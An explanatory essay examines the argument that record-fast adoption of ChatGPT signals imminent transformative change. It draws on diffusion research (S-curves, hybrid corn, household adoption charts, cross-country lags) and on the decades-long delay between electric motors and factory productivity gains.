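# Does faster technology adoption mean faster transformative change?

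## The argument and the terms it needs

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. It is a form of generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, code or other content on request. It had a million users in as little as five days, according to Fortune (2023). At the start of February 2023, the Swiss bank UBS estimated that 100 million people had used it in January, which would make it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. This is an outside estimate based on website traffic data from the analytics firm Similarweb, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). TikTok took about nine months to reach 100 million users and Instagram about two and a half years, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023), a short commentary from the Washington think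 tank ITIF.

Many people took this speed as a sign of something larger. António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, told the Security Council in 2023 that the speed and reach of AI were "utterly unprecedented". His evidence was that printed books took more than fifty years to become widely available across Europe, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. The comparison is uneven because the first figure is about wide availability across a continent, while the second counts people worldwide who opened a website at least once in a month. Those 100 million users were roughly one in eighty of the world's people.

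### The argument in steps

People who reason from uptake to upheaval rarely write out the steps. In full, the argument is:

1. People take up new technologies faster than earlier generations took up theirs.
2. They have taken up AI faster than any technology before it.
3. The faster a technology spreads, the faster society changes.
4. So transformative change is near.

*Adoption* here means the decision of a person, household or firm to use a technology, and *diffusion* is the spread of adoption through a population. *Adoption speed* is the time a technology takes to go from one stated share of a stated population to another, for example from 10% to 50% of US households.

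*Transformative change* is economic or social change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, traces the idea of "transformative AI" to Holden Karnofsky, who used this standard in 2016, when he worked at the funder Open Philanthropy. (Language models drafted most of the report's text and its authors checked it.) Forecasters often quantify transformative change as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. For a world economy growing by 3% a year, that would mean growing by 30% and doubling in under three years instead of about 23.

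Some data support step 1. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, fitted a line through the histories of household technologies in the United States in its July 2025 analysis, *After the ChatGPT Moment*. On that line, the time to reach 70% of households fell from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 in 2000. The futurist Ray Kurzweil holds a much stronger version of the same premise, in which each technology's curve is steeper than the last.

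Step 2 is nearly right. If ChatGPT had followed Epoch AI's line, it would have taken about eight years to reach 10% of Americans. Counting weekly users, it took just under two. The starting date is debatable, though. Counting from GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, adds two years to the time taken to reach 100 million users, which is still quick. Counting from the first language models of any kind makes it decades. Measuring the time between two shares of the population avoids most of this problem because it does not depend on a launch date.

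"Faster than any technology" is still a little too strong, because Epoch AI names two plausible exceptions: the phone game Pokémon Go (though its figure counts downloads, not monthly users) and Threads, Meta's app for short public posts. Threads is also evidence against step 3. It spread quickly, but nobody thinks it is as historically important as ChatGPT, as we would expect if faster adoption meant faster social change.

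The argument therefore depends almost entirely on step 3, the only step that connects adoption (steps 1 and 2) to change (step 4). People usually offer no evidence for step 3.

### Three different conclusions

Step 4 is also looser than it looks, because people hang at least three claims on it.

Some mean that society now changes faster than it used to. Supporting this claim requires a record of outcomes that shows acceleration. One obvious measure is productivity, either as output per hour worked or as output per unit of labour and capital combined, which economists call total factor productivity. Another is the kinds of work people do. The dates on which households bought their first telephone or microwave are a record of purchases, and linking purchases to outcomes requires a further argument.

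Others mean that capable AI will spread quickly once it exists. Adoption speed is relevant to this claim, but supports it only if future uses of AI resemble those that have already spread. People could try ChatGPT in a browser, on devices they already owned, without rebuilding a workplace or satisfying a regulator. A system that diagnoses patients or runs a production line faces quite different conditions, so evidence for the claim has to cover demanding uses like these as well as the easy ones.

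The boldest claim is that *superintelligence*, an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive work, will arrive soon. Rapid adoption of an existing product does not show how close such a system is, because adoption depends on the product's price, convenience and usefulness. A forecast of superintelligence needs evidence about how quickly AI systems' capabilities are improving and how far *AI research automation*, the use of AI systems to build better ones, has progressed.

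Anyone who holds that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks) is on the horizon has a lot to defend, even before that evidence is considered. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) lists three claims they must defend: that non-biological intelligence is possible and we could recognise it, that the historical process stays much the same over the long run, and that technology keeps progressing exponentially. User counts don't show whether machine intelligence is possible. They bear on the claim about exponential progress only if we treat uptake as a measure of technical advance, which begs the question.

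Adoption can indirectly help improve AI capabilities, because revenue from paying users can pay for the next model. AI companies often state this revenue as a *run rate*, which is current revenue scaled up to a full year, not revenue booked over a year. Sarma and colleagues use "takeoff" for the speed at which capabilities improve and "diffusion" for the speed at which existing capabilities transform the economy. They have good reason to separate the two, because takeoff could be fast inside a few laboratories while diffusion outside stayed slow, and adoption statistics would then show almost no sign of the takeoff.

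### The S-curve

Adoption usually follows an *S-curve*: slow at first, then fast, then flat near a ceiling. The classic study is Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, a Chicago dissertation on how American farmers switched to a new kind of seed, bred by crossing inbred lines of maize. Griliches fitted a logistic curve to the share of corn acreage under hybrid seed, state by state. In modern notation the curve is

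$$A(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

where $A(t)$ is the share of the population that has adopted by time $t$, $K$ is the ceiling, $r$ is the growth rate and $t_0$ is the midpoint, the moment at which adoption reaches half the ceiling. Growth at any moment is proportional both to the adoption already achieved and to the fraction of the ceiling still left to fill, so the curve is steepest in the middle.

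The time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling follows in two lines. Adoption stands at $0.1K$ when $e^{-r(t-t_0)} = 9$, that is, at $t = t_0 - \ln 9 / r$. It stands at $0.9K$ when the same term equals $1/9$, at $t = t_0 + \ln 9 / r$. The gap is

$$\frac{2 \ln 9}{r} = \frac{\ln 81}{r} \approx \frac{4.4}{r}$$

and the ceiling has dropped out of it.

Hybrid seed covered 6% of Iowa's corn acreage in 1935 and 90% in 1940. With a ceiling of 100%, $\ln\left(A/(K-A)\right)$, which rises in a straight line on a logistic curve, goes from −2.75 to 2.20 in those five years. The growth rate $r$ is therefore about 0.99 a year, the midpoint falls late in 1937, and adoption takes about 4.4 years to rise from 10% to 90%. A region with half that growth rate would need almost nine years.

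The growth rate $r$ determines how fast a technology spreads, and the ceiling $K$ determines how widely it is finally adopted. A gadget with a ceiling of 5% of households can have the same high $r$ as one with a ceiling of 95%. The ceiling is also hard to predict early on, when the curve is nearly a pure exponential, $K e^{r(t-t_0)}$, and a high ceiling with a late midpoint fits the data about as well as a low ceiling with an early one. Fisher and Severini give the example of the forecaster Theodore Modis, who has fitted a very large number of S-curves. In 2005 he fitted one to data on internet use and got a ceiling of about 72%, but about 92% of Americans now use the internet.

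Neither parameter measures what each use achieves. Hybrid corn is an unusually clear example, because its yield advantage can't be worked out from its adoption curves. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) points out that hybrids yielded about 15 to 20% more than the old varieties, and that this advantage was much the same from one area to another. But the speeds and ceilings of adoption differed widely. By 1959 adoption was close to 100% in most of the Corn Belt, while it had levelled off at 30 to 60% in the western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota.

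Yet farmers switched fastest where switching was most profitable, which is the best support for step 3. A 15% gain is worth 7.5 bushels on an acre that yields 50 but only 3 on an acre that yields 20. Griliches found that such differences in profit, along with the size of farms' corn plantings, explained much of the variation in both speed and ceiling. So adoption speed can indicate how much adopters benefit. The comparison works because the seed did the same job everywhere. A seed, a refrigerator and a free website differ as much in the price, effort and risk of trying them as they do in benefit, so a fast curve may only mean that trying the technology takes no money, effort or risk.

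### Breadth and intensity

Griliches measured the spread of hybrid corn by the share of land planted with it. The share of farmers who had tried it would have been much higher, because almost no farmer planted all his corn with hybrid seed the first time he tried it. *Breadth of use* is the share of people, households or firms that use a technology at all. *Intensity of use* is how much adopters use it, for example the share of their work hours in which they do. A monthly user count is a generous measure of breadth, because it includes anyone who visited even once that month.

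For AI, the number of users and the intensity of use have not moved together, and intensity is much harder to measure. Epoch AI calculates that paying subscribers, who are more likely to use the best models, fell from about 5.5% to 4% of ChatGPT's users between January 2024 and April 2025. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the volume of tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes) across OpenAI's systems grew fiftyfold between November 2023 and October 2024. The number of users grew at most about threefold, so tokens per user may have risen as much as twentyfold, although longer replies from the models may account for part of that. Survey results are also mixed. Pew found little change between 2022 and 2024 in how often Americans said they interacted with AI, while Gallup found that frequent use nearly doubled, from 11% to 19%, between 2023 and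 2025.

### From a working system to a changed society

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasts of AI tend to blur:

- *Capability existence*: the first system with a given ability exists, probably inside the company that built it.
- *Operational deployment*: people use that ability in widely available products or in their ordinary work, but broad effects on society have yet to appear.
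- *Societal transformation onset*: AI begins to affect productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics measurably and on a significant scale.

ChatGPT's 100 million users are a measure of deployment, the middle stage. The four-step argument uses that measure to predict transformation and, in its boldest form, a capability that does not exist yet.

People disagree about how far apart the stages are. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires the economy to adopt the machines, the median date was 2116. Part of that 69-year gap comes from the wording of the questions, which strongly affects the results of such surveys, but most respondents evidently do not think that transformation arrives together with capability. A researcher who expects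 AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right.

A *general-purpose technology* has many uses, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. History suggests a long gap between its adoption and its wider effects. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption of electric power. The usual explanation is that a technology raises productivity only after *complementary investment* in the buildings, skills, software and reorganisation it needs. The RAND paper argues that AI may not have to repeat this timetable, because companies can distribute software almost instantly over the internet and a capable enough system might help with its own deployment.

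That possibility is central to what they call the "rapid diffusion" position. Its proponents cite ChatGPT's record growth, but by RAND's account their main point is that much more capable systems will adapt to the organisations that use them, learn on the job and remove obstacles to their own adoption, while commercial and geopolitical rivalry pushes everyone to adopt. Proponents of the "slow diffusion" position argue that regulation, legal liability and the need to reorganise and build infrastructure delay adoption, however capable the system is. Robots and factories take time to build, and workers or voters may resist. They would judge progress by how deeply the economy has absorbed the technology rather than by the number of sign-ups.

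The same facts fit both positions. AI barely shows up in aggregate statistics, which is what we would expect if integration were slow, but also in the early years of a technology that later proved transformative. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the dispute may stay open until people can watch systems far more capable than today's run into real barriers. The strongest case for rapid diffusion therefore rests on what future systems could do, and very little on ChatGPT's first two months.

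## The chart that shows technologies spreading ever faster

Step 1 of the argument, that adoption keeps getting faster, is popular in large part because of a chart that circulates in two versions. One shows how many years each technology took to go from invention to use by a quarter of Americans. The other plots the share of American households that owned each technology in each year. Its curves are S-shaped, and the later ones are mostly steeper.

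Ray Kurzweil drew the first version of the chart and presented it under the heading "Mass Use of Inventions" (Kurzweil, 2006). It shows that the telephone took half a century to reach a quarter of the American population, while the Web took seven years. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so exponential progress would appear as a straight line, and Kurzweil called the actual result better than exponential. He took the chart as a measure of how quickly people introduce and adopt new ways of doing things, and put it next to a second chart that plots biological and technological evolution as one accelerating sequence.

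In 2014 The Economist redrew Kurzweil's chart using data from the website of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). DeSilver (2014) shared it in *Chart of the Week*, a short piece for the Pew Research Center, along with Kurzweil's conclusion that the pace will keep accelerating until human and machine intelligence merge around 2045. So people were using adoption times to forecast superhuman intelligence well before ChatGPT.

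W. Michael Cox and Richard Alm of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published the household version of the chart in a 1997 essay, *Time Well Spent*, and again in a New York Times op-ed in February 2008. In 2013 Rita McGrath used a redrawn copy in Harvard Business Review to argue that adoption is speeding up. Her example was that the telephone took decades to reach half of households, while the cellphone took five years or less. Neumann traces this history in *The Illusion of Acceleration*, a 2024 post on the blog Reaction Wheel. He complains that Cox and Alm gave only vague sources, but he found their numbers similar to better documented ones. The data are therefore mostly sound, and the problem is what people infer from them.

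### When the clock starts

Kurzweil's version depends on the date of invention chosen for each technology, and a small change in how those dates are chosen can make the trend disappear. Vox published a chart based on his data in 2014, and Matt Novak criticized it the next day in Gizmodo's *No, Tech Adoption Is Not Speeding Up*. He pointed out that the chart dated older technologies from an early experiment or demonstration, but newer ones from when the public could get them.

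| Technology | Start date in the Vox chart | What happened then | Date of the first demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 1897 | One of Marconi's experiments | 1897 |
| Television | 1926 | John Logie Baird's first public demonstration | 1926 |
| Mobile phone | 1983 | Commercial launch | Mid-1970s |
| Internet | 1991 | Public release of the Web | 1969 |

The 1969 date marks the first message between two computers on the Arpanet, the internet's forerunner. By Kurzweil's count, the Web took seven years to reach a quarter of Americans, which it would have done in about 1998. Counting from 1969, the internet took 29 years to reach that share, a little longer than television, which passed a quarter of homes about 25 years after Baird's demonstration.

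The exponential trend also doesn't hold if every technology is dated from its commercial launch. ITIF's *Technology Feels Like It’s Accelerating—Because You’ve Been Watching Too Many TED Talks* (2019) reports that television was in half of American homes eight years after its launch, so it must have reached a quarter of them sooner, in about the same time as the Web. This comparison is rough, because the television figure is a share of homes and the Web figure is a share of people. The telephone still looks slow under any dating rule, but one slow early technology doesn't establish an exponential trend.

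Novak asked readers not to share his corrected graph either, because "invention" is too messy a concept to use as a starting point. He preferred to measure how long a technology took to go from about 5% of households to 50%. He admitted that this range is just as arbitrary, but it is at least the same for every technology.

### Fixed shares and missing failures

Several old technologies look quick when we measure how long they took to go from one fixed share of households to another. Refrigerators went from 8% of American households in 1930 to 44% by the end of the decade, during the Great Depression. Radio went from 10% in 1925 to 68% ten years later, according to ITIF. Television spread faster than either, and the personal computer, introduced decades later, spread more slowly than radio or television.

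The logistic curve puts these figures on a common scale. If we assume a ceiling of 100% of households, radio's growth rate $r$ is about 0.30 a year, which implies roughly 15 years from 10% to 90%. The refrigerator's is about 0.23, or 19 years. Household electricity, which went from 8% in 1907 to 68% in 1929, has an $r$ of only 0.15 and would need 30 years. Two points per curve give a crude estimate, but it is good enough to show that radio spread faster than the refrigerator, which took off later.

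The household chart is also flawed because it leaves out technologies that households did not adopt. ITIF's recent examples are home robots (on sale since 2002), Fitbit wristbands (2007), consumer 3D printers (2010) and virtual-reality goggles (2015). In 2019, each was in far fewer than half of American homes, even though all but the goggles had been on sale for at least nine years.

Leaving out such products makes technology in general look more successful than it is, and it also biases the trend. Suppose a chart's data end in 2005 and it includes only technologies that have reached 70% of households. A technology that went on sale in 1905 qualifies even if it took a century to reach that level, but one that went on sale in 1985 qualifies only if it took 20 years or less. The chart therefore includes slow successes from the early twentieth century but leaves out slow ones from the late twentieth,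 some of which may still be spreading. Average adoption times would appear to fall even if the speed of adoption hadn't changed.

Epoch AI had this problem when it refitted the household data, which end in 2005. It kept only the technologies that had passed 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of households, so it had to drop the internet. Epoch AI acknowledges the selection bias but thinks it does not substantially change the result. Still, nobody observed the 17 years at the end of its fitted line for 70%, because a technology launched in 2000 had been on sale for only five years by 2005.

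In the same refit, the time to reach high shares of households fell the most, while the time to reach 10% did not fall at all across the full set of technologies. Among those that went on to reach 70%, the fitted time to 10% rose slightly, though with so few technologies this is probably noise. ChatGPT's record is for this early stage of adoption. It reached 10% of Americans in two years, far below the flat fitted line, which makes it an exception to the historical pattern rather than a continuation of it.

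### The acceleration that does exist

Marketing researchers have studied the question more carefully, and most of them find acceleration. *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* (2000), by Van den Bulte, covers 31 electrical household durables in the United States between 1923 and 1996. Van den Bulte fitted logistic curves to all 31 at once and estimated each product's ceiling as well as its speed, so products with low ceilings could stay in the sample.

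A product that reached 5% of households in 1946 took an estimated 13.8 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, compared with 6.9 years for one that reached 5% in 1980. The logistic curve's $r$ doubled from about 0.32 to 0.64, growing by roughly 2% a year.

Two per cent a year is also close to the long-run growth rate of American income per head, and the two are probably related. Van den Bulte found that rising purchasing power, unemployment, demographic change and the changing mix of products together explained almost all the differences in speed, with no trend left over. He saw no need to assume that households had become keener on new things. ITIF makes the same point about the telephone, arguing that even a very good product spreads slowly when most of the population is poor. So the acceleration is real, but it reflects changes in the buyers more than in the technologies, and it gives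 no reason to expect adoption to speed up further if household incomes stall.

One of Van den Bulte's findings seems to contradict the fixed-share figures. He lists personal computers among the products that spread faster than others after passing 5% of households, yet they took longer than radio and television to reach fixed shares of all households. The likely explanation is that his estimated ceiling for computers was too low, which would shorten the climb to 90% of it. His data stop in 1996, when many households still had no computer. Products that needed heavy investment in infrastructure, such as radio and the cellular telephone, also spread quickly by his measure, presumably because much of the delay came before they reached 5%.

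All this concerns new categories of product. A new generation of an existing product, such as the DVD player after the video recorder, tends to take off sooner after launch than its predecessor did, but then spreads no faster. Even the earlier takeoff seems to come more from the passage of time, which brings richer buyers and better channels of information, than from being a later generation. Comparing the first mobile phones with the latest model therefore doesn't measure how fast households take up a new kind of product.

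### Why some products spread quickly

Income can't explain why two products sold to the same households in the same decade spread at different speeds. The standard answer comes from the sociologist Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations* names five attributes that matter:

- *Relative advantage* is how much better the product is than what people already have, taking its cost into account. Refrigerators spread faster than stand-alone freezers mainly because they were more useful to most people.
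- *Compatibility* is how well it fits people's habits, values and needs, and the ideas they already know.
- *Complexity* is how hard it is to understand and use. A buyer could take a radio home and listen to it, but in 1981 a buyer of a personal computer had to work out what it was for.
- *Trialability* is how easily people can test it without spending much time or money.
- *Observability* is how easily they can see other people benefiting from it.

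Rogers thought that these five attributes explain between 49% and 87% of the variation in how fast innovations spread. Neumann traced that range and found that Rogers cites an earlier edition of his own book and everyone else cites Rogers. The attributes are better used as a checklist than as a measured law. ChatGPT, which was free and which people used by typing into a box, does well on all five.

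McGrath's comparison of the telephone with the cellphone is misleading because cellphones were compatible with the existing telephone network. The first telephone subscribers had hardly anyone to call, and each new subscriber needed a wire. The first cellphone owners could call everyone who had a landline, using a network built over the previous century, so cellphones spread faster. Infrastructure also affects adoption within a single country and year. According to Gizmodo, 68% of American homes had electricity in 1929, or 85% excluding farm dwellings. Farms lagged because power lines did not reach them.

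Only relative advantage directly concerns how much good a product does. The other attributes can lead people to quickly adopt something that does them little good, which matters for step 3, the claim that faster spread means faster social change. The electric knife went on sale in the United States in 1964 and was in about a third of households by 1971. The electric blender took three times as long to reach that share. The knife was easy to understand and suited a kitchen full of electric gadgets, but it was little better than an ordinary knife, and people stopped using it. Far more households own blenders today, so the speed of adoption was a poor guide to which product would last.

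### Waves

Neumann uses these attributes to build a theory of why adoption seems to accelerate. Innovations come in waves that grow out of a common technology, and the early ones spread slowly. Electric lighting was plainly better than gas, but it had to wait for power stations and for a decision between direct and alternating current. Each decision of this kind left later products with less to wait for, so electrical products spread faster and faster in the decades after 1894, which Neumann treats as the start of electrification. Adoption slowed again when the first information technology products arrived in 1971, then sped up towards the present.

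People who live near the end of a technological wave remember how change sped up but forget how slowly it began. If this is right, the feeling of unprecedented acceleration should also have appeared late in the age of electricity, and it did. In 1970 the futurist Alvin Toffler compared the changes around him to the shift from barbarism to civilisation.

Neumann cites a 2005 survey of general-purpose technologies by the economists Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau, which compares the uptake of electricity with that of information technology almost eight decades later. He sees no change in the rate of adoption between the two. This is a better test than comparing the telephone with the cellphone, because electricity and information technology were each at the foundation of their wave and neither could use much of the other's infrastructure.

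But there are only two waves, and the fit is loose within each. Radio spread quickly in the 1920s and 1930s, long before the age of electrical gadgets was over. Neumann himself says one has to squint at the household chart to see the pattern. He also argues that faster communication once sped up adoption but can't do so again, because news now travels instantly. That may be true, but communication is only one of the causes. Another is that households got richer, which can still continue.

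On the wave account, ChatGPT spread quickly because its users already had browsers, smartphones and decades of practice in typing questions into boxes. Speed alone doesn't show whether it is a late product of information technology or the first product of something new, although on Neumann's account the first product of a new wave should have spread slowly.

### Two centuries and 166 countries

American households are a narrow sample. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) covers 15 technologies, from steamships and railways to the internet, in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. For most countries, the records show how much of a technology the country used, such as tons of shipping, telephones or kilowatt-hours, but not what share of people or firms had adopted it.

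Comin and Hobijn's method rests on the shape of these counts. They rise steeply just after a country starts to use a technology and then flatten. In simplified form, leaving out the adjustment for national income, the curve is

$$\ln y_t = \beta_1 + \beta_2 t + \beta_3 \ln(t - \tau - D)$$

where $y_t$ is the amount of the technology in use in year $t$, $\tau$ is the year of its invention and $D$ is the *adoption lag*, the number of years before the country began to use it. The last term adds $\beta_3/(t-\tau-D)$ to the growth rate. This is large in the first years after adoption and then fades, so the flatter the curve is in a given year, the earlier the country must have started. Merchant shipping is an example. The curves for steam and motor ships imply that the United States adopted them in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. The first American steamboat patent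 dates from 1788, which makes the American lag 25 years.

The method fails fairly often. Of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology with enough data, Comin and Hobijn could use 836. For most of the rest, the method estimated that the country had adopted the technology more than ten years before anyone invented it.

Among the usable cases, the average lag was 47 years (45 in the published version, Comin and Hobijn (2010)) and the median was 35. For each decade later that a technology was invented, the lag between its invention and its arrival in a country shrank by 4.3 years on average. The rate was almost the same before and after 1950, so neither computers nor post-war globalisation can have started the trend.

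Part of this decline may come from the same selection problem that affects the household chart. The data end in 2003, so a technology dated to 1983, as the internet is in this kind of work, can't show a lag of more than 20 years. Countries that took longer to adopt it aren't in the sample. The slope for older technologies is more trustworthy, because even a technology invented in 1900 had a century to reach other countries.

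An adoption lag also differs from adoption speed. It measures how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, not how quickly people there take it up afterwards. The evidence supports part of step 1. New technologies now reach most countries sooner after their invention than they did in the nineteenth century. In the United States, household products that succeeded went on to fill their market faster in 1980 than in 1946, mostly because households had more money. The evidence does not support Kurzweil's exponential law, or the idea that each generation of Americans has been quicker than the last to try new things.

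### Arriving sooner, used less

The same data can be used to test step 3 directly. In the equation above, $D$ shifts a country's curve sideways, and $\beta_1$ shifts it up or down. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) uses the vertical shift to measure how intensively each country uses a technology. It corrects for national income, so a poor country doesn't score low merely because its economy is small. The sample covers 25 technologies and 139 countries, divided into 17 Western countries (including Japan) and the rest.

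They then asked how both measures depend on the year in which a technology was invented. Their fitted lines give these typical values:

| | Technology invented in 1820 | Technology invented in 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption lag, Western countries | 37 years | 11 years |
| Adoption lag, other countries | 79 years | 14 years |
| Intensity of use in other countries, relative to Western ones | 55% | 25% |

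The gap in arrival times almost closed, while the gap in use more than doubled. Over the same period, average income in Western countries went from 1.9 times that in the rest of the world in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000.

To see whether the two developments are connected, Comin and Mestieri put the estimated trends into a model of economic growth. In the model, the changing pattern of diffusion alone made the income gap grow by a factor of 2.9, compared with an actual factor of 3.9. The published version, Comin and Mestieri (2018), attributes a significant part of the divergence in the nineteenth century to late arrival, and the divergence in the twentieth to low intensity of use.

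This is a simulation, and it does not explain why poorer countries use technologies less. The trend in intensity is also loose. The year of invention accounts for only 11% of the variation in intensity outside the West, and the widest average gaps are for harvesters and cars, not the internet. But the trend holds when Comin and Mestieri let the curves bend differently in different countries, or let demand for technology rise faster or slower than income.

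Newer data give a little more reason for hope. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization's 2026 report, extends the sample to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones and renewable energy. Adoption lags fell from 50 years for pre-1950 technologies to 15 for post-2000 ones. Developing economies still use technologies only 53% as intensively as advanced economies do on average, but the gap shows signs of narrowing for post-2000 technologies.

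*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, an older paper by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that countries' use of a typical technology converges by about 4% a year, and that it has converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925. This is compatible with the finding of divergence. Countries that start late catch up on any given technology over time, but with newer technologies they have tended to level off further behind the leaders.

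The countries whose lags shrank the most fell further behind the others as a group, although they should have gained if faster spread meant faster change. Some individual countries did gain, and they are the best evidence that faster spread does mean faster change. Japan adopted steamships as late as Latin America did, but adopted twentieth-century technologies sooner than the average rich country. Its income per head went from 42% of the average for the OECD (the club of rich countries) in 1870 to 26% above it in 1980. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan closed their lags in the second half of the twentieth century and grew by about 6% a year. Comin and Hobijn attribute at least a quarter of the income differences between countries to the timing of adoption. In an earlier paper, also on 15 technologies and 166 countries, Comin and Mestieri attribute about 40% to intensity of use.

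## Electric power in American factories

Even heavy use of a new technology can leave productivity almost unchanged for decades. By 1919, electric motors made up more than half of the power capacity in American factories, yet output per hour was growing no faster than it had when factories ran mostly on steam. Its growth sped up sharply only in the 1920s. The economist Paul David made this delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), where he used it to explain why computers had so far done little to raise measured productivity.

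### Four decades of motors

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates its first use for driving factory machinery to about a year later. Early motors produced less than one horsepower. Larger ones arrived in 1885, and the Edison company encouraged factories to buy them because its generators ran lamps at night and had spare capacity by day. By 1889, American factories had just over 15,000 horsepower of electric motors, about a quarter of 1% of their total capacity for driving machinery.

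The table's productivity row uses the index of output per hour that Devine reproduces. The household figure for 1899 comes from David and is for electric lighting.

| | 1899 | 1909 | 1919 | 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric share of factory power capacity | under 5% | 25% | 53% | 78% |
| Yearly growth in factory output per hour over the previous ten years | 1.4% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| Share of homes with electricity | 3% | 8% (1907) | 35% (1920) | 68% |

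Faster adoption of electric power did not coincide with faster productivity growth in American factories. The electric share of factory power rose by 28 percentage points in the 1910s and by 25 in the 1920s, but productivity grew only about a fifth as fast in the 1910s as in the 1920s. Between 1919 and 1929, factories raised their output by 64% while using 5% fewer hours of labour.

Homes and factories took up electricity at nearly the same speed. With a ceiling of 100%, the logistic growth rate $r$ is about 0.14 a year for factory power and 0.15 for household wiring. Homes reached the halfway mark around 1924, about six years after factories. But the effects were quite different. Wired homes often had electric light and little else, and even in 1930 few households had a refrigerator. Any housework that appliances saved was unpaid, so productivity statistics did not count the savings.

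### One large motor

Before electricity, a single steam engine or water wheel usually drove every machine in a factory. It turned iron or steel line shafts, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried power between floors through holes in the ceiling. On each floor, more belts connected the line shafts to shorter shafts, and the shorter shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order in which the work was done.

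All the shafts turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. When a line shaft or the engine broke down, work stopped in a whole room or the whole factory.

Manufacturers at first replaced the engine with a motor and kept everything else. In 1895 a professor from Columbia University visited a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, and found two motors in the basement, near the engines they had replaced. One drove 1,200 looms and the other 500, through the existing shafts. The mill could now draw its power from a dam upriver, but the looms had not been moved, and one failure could still stop hundreds of them.

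Cheaper power alone could not save much. If an input accounts for a share $s$ of total cost, and a new technology cuts spending on that input by a fraction $d$, total cost falls by

$$s \times d$$

Devine puts energy at 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production. A 25% saving on energy therefore cut total cost by at most 0.75%, and even free energy would have cut it by no more than 3%.

An intermediate system, group drive, gave each group of machines its own motor and a short line shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting in perhaps 40 workshops. A manager could shut down one workshop without stopping the others, and architects could put workshops in wings at right angles to the main building, where a central shaft could hardly reach. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but within each workshop the shaft still largely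 determined where machines stood.

### A motor on every machine

Unit drive gave each machine its own motor. It did away with the shafts, and with them several constraints on the factory:

- *The building.* Long shafts wasted power through friction, which favoured compact buildings with several floors near the engine. Wires could carry power across a wide site with little loss. A single-storey plant became practical, and its walls and roof could be lighter because they no longer held up the shafting.
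- *The order of work.* Managers could arrange machines in the sequence of production, so that material moved forward and did not double back. This mattered because moving material around accounted for over 20% of the average factory's wage bill, by one estimate from 1934. With the ceiling clear, overhead cranes could also reach any part of the floor.
- *Downtime.* A failed motor stopped one machine. A factory could rearrange or extend one department while the rest kept working.

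Motors also held a steadier speed than slipping belts, and factories became cleaner and better lit. In 1901 the same Columbia professor, Francis Crocker, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These estimates came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, so they are probably too high, but they are many times larger than any possible saving on energy. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

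### The rest of the investment

Factories got the full benefit of electric motors only after they had bought or changed many other things. Unit drive needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand. In 1901 most machine tools were still not designed to connect directly to a motor. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their products, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend.

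Factories also needed a cheap supply of electricity. In 1909 they generated the power for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, but by 1919 they bought the power for 57% of it from utilities. Gains also depended on proper installation. From 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and supplied engineers free of charge to install them.

Old factories were another obstacle. The owner of a working plant has already paid for it, so replacing it makes sense only if

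$$c_{\text{new}} + k < c_{\text{old}}$$

where $c_{\text{new}}$ and $c_{\text{old}}$ are the running costs per unit of output in the new and old plants, and $k$ is the cost per unit of building the new one. A firm that needs a new factory anyway has to pay for a building either way, so it will choose the electric design much sooner. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute the slow pace before the 1920s largely to this problem. Many firms simply added motors to the equipment they had. A shoe factory in Maine was still turning its line shafts with electric motors in 1962.

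This is how complementary investment generally works. A new technology first does an old job a little more cheaply, and the gain can't exceed what the old job cost. The larger gain comes from arrangements that the old technology ruled out, and it arrives once adopters have paid for the new equipment, learned the new methods and given up the old arrangements. Adoption statistics usually count the purchase of the technology, which may happen long before the other changes. A motor that turned 1,200 looms through old shafts counted as electric power, just as motors on individual machines did.

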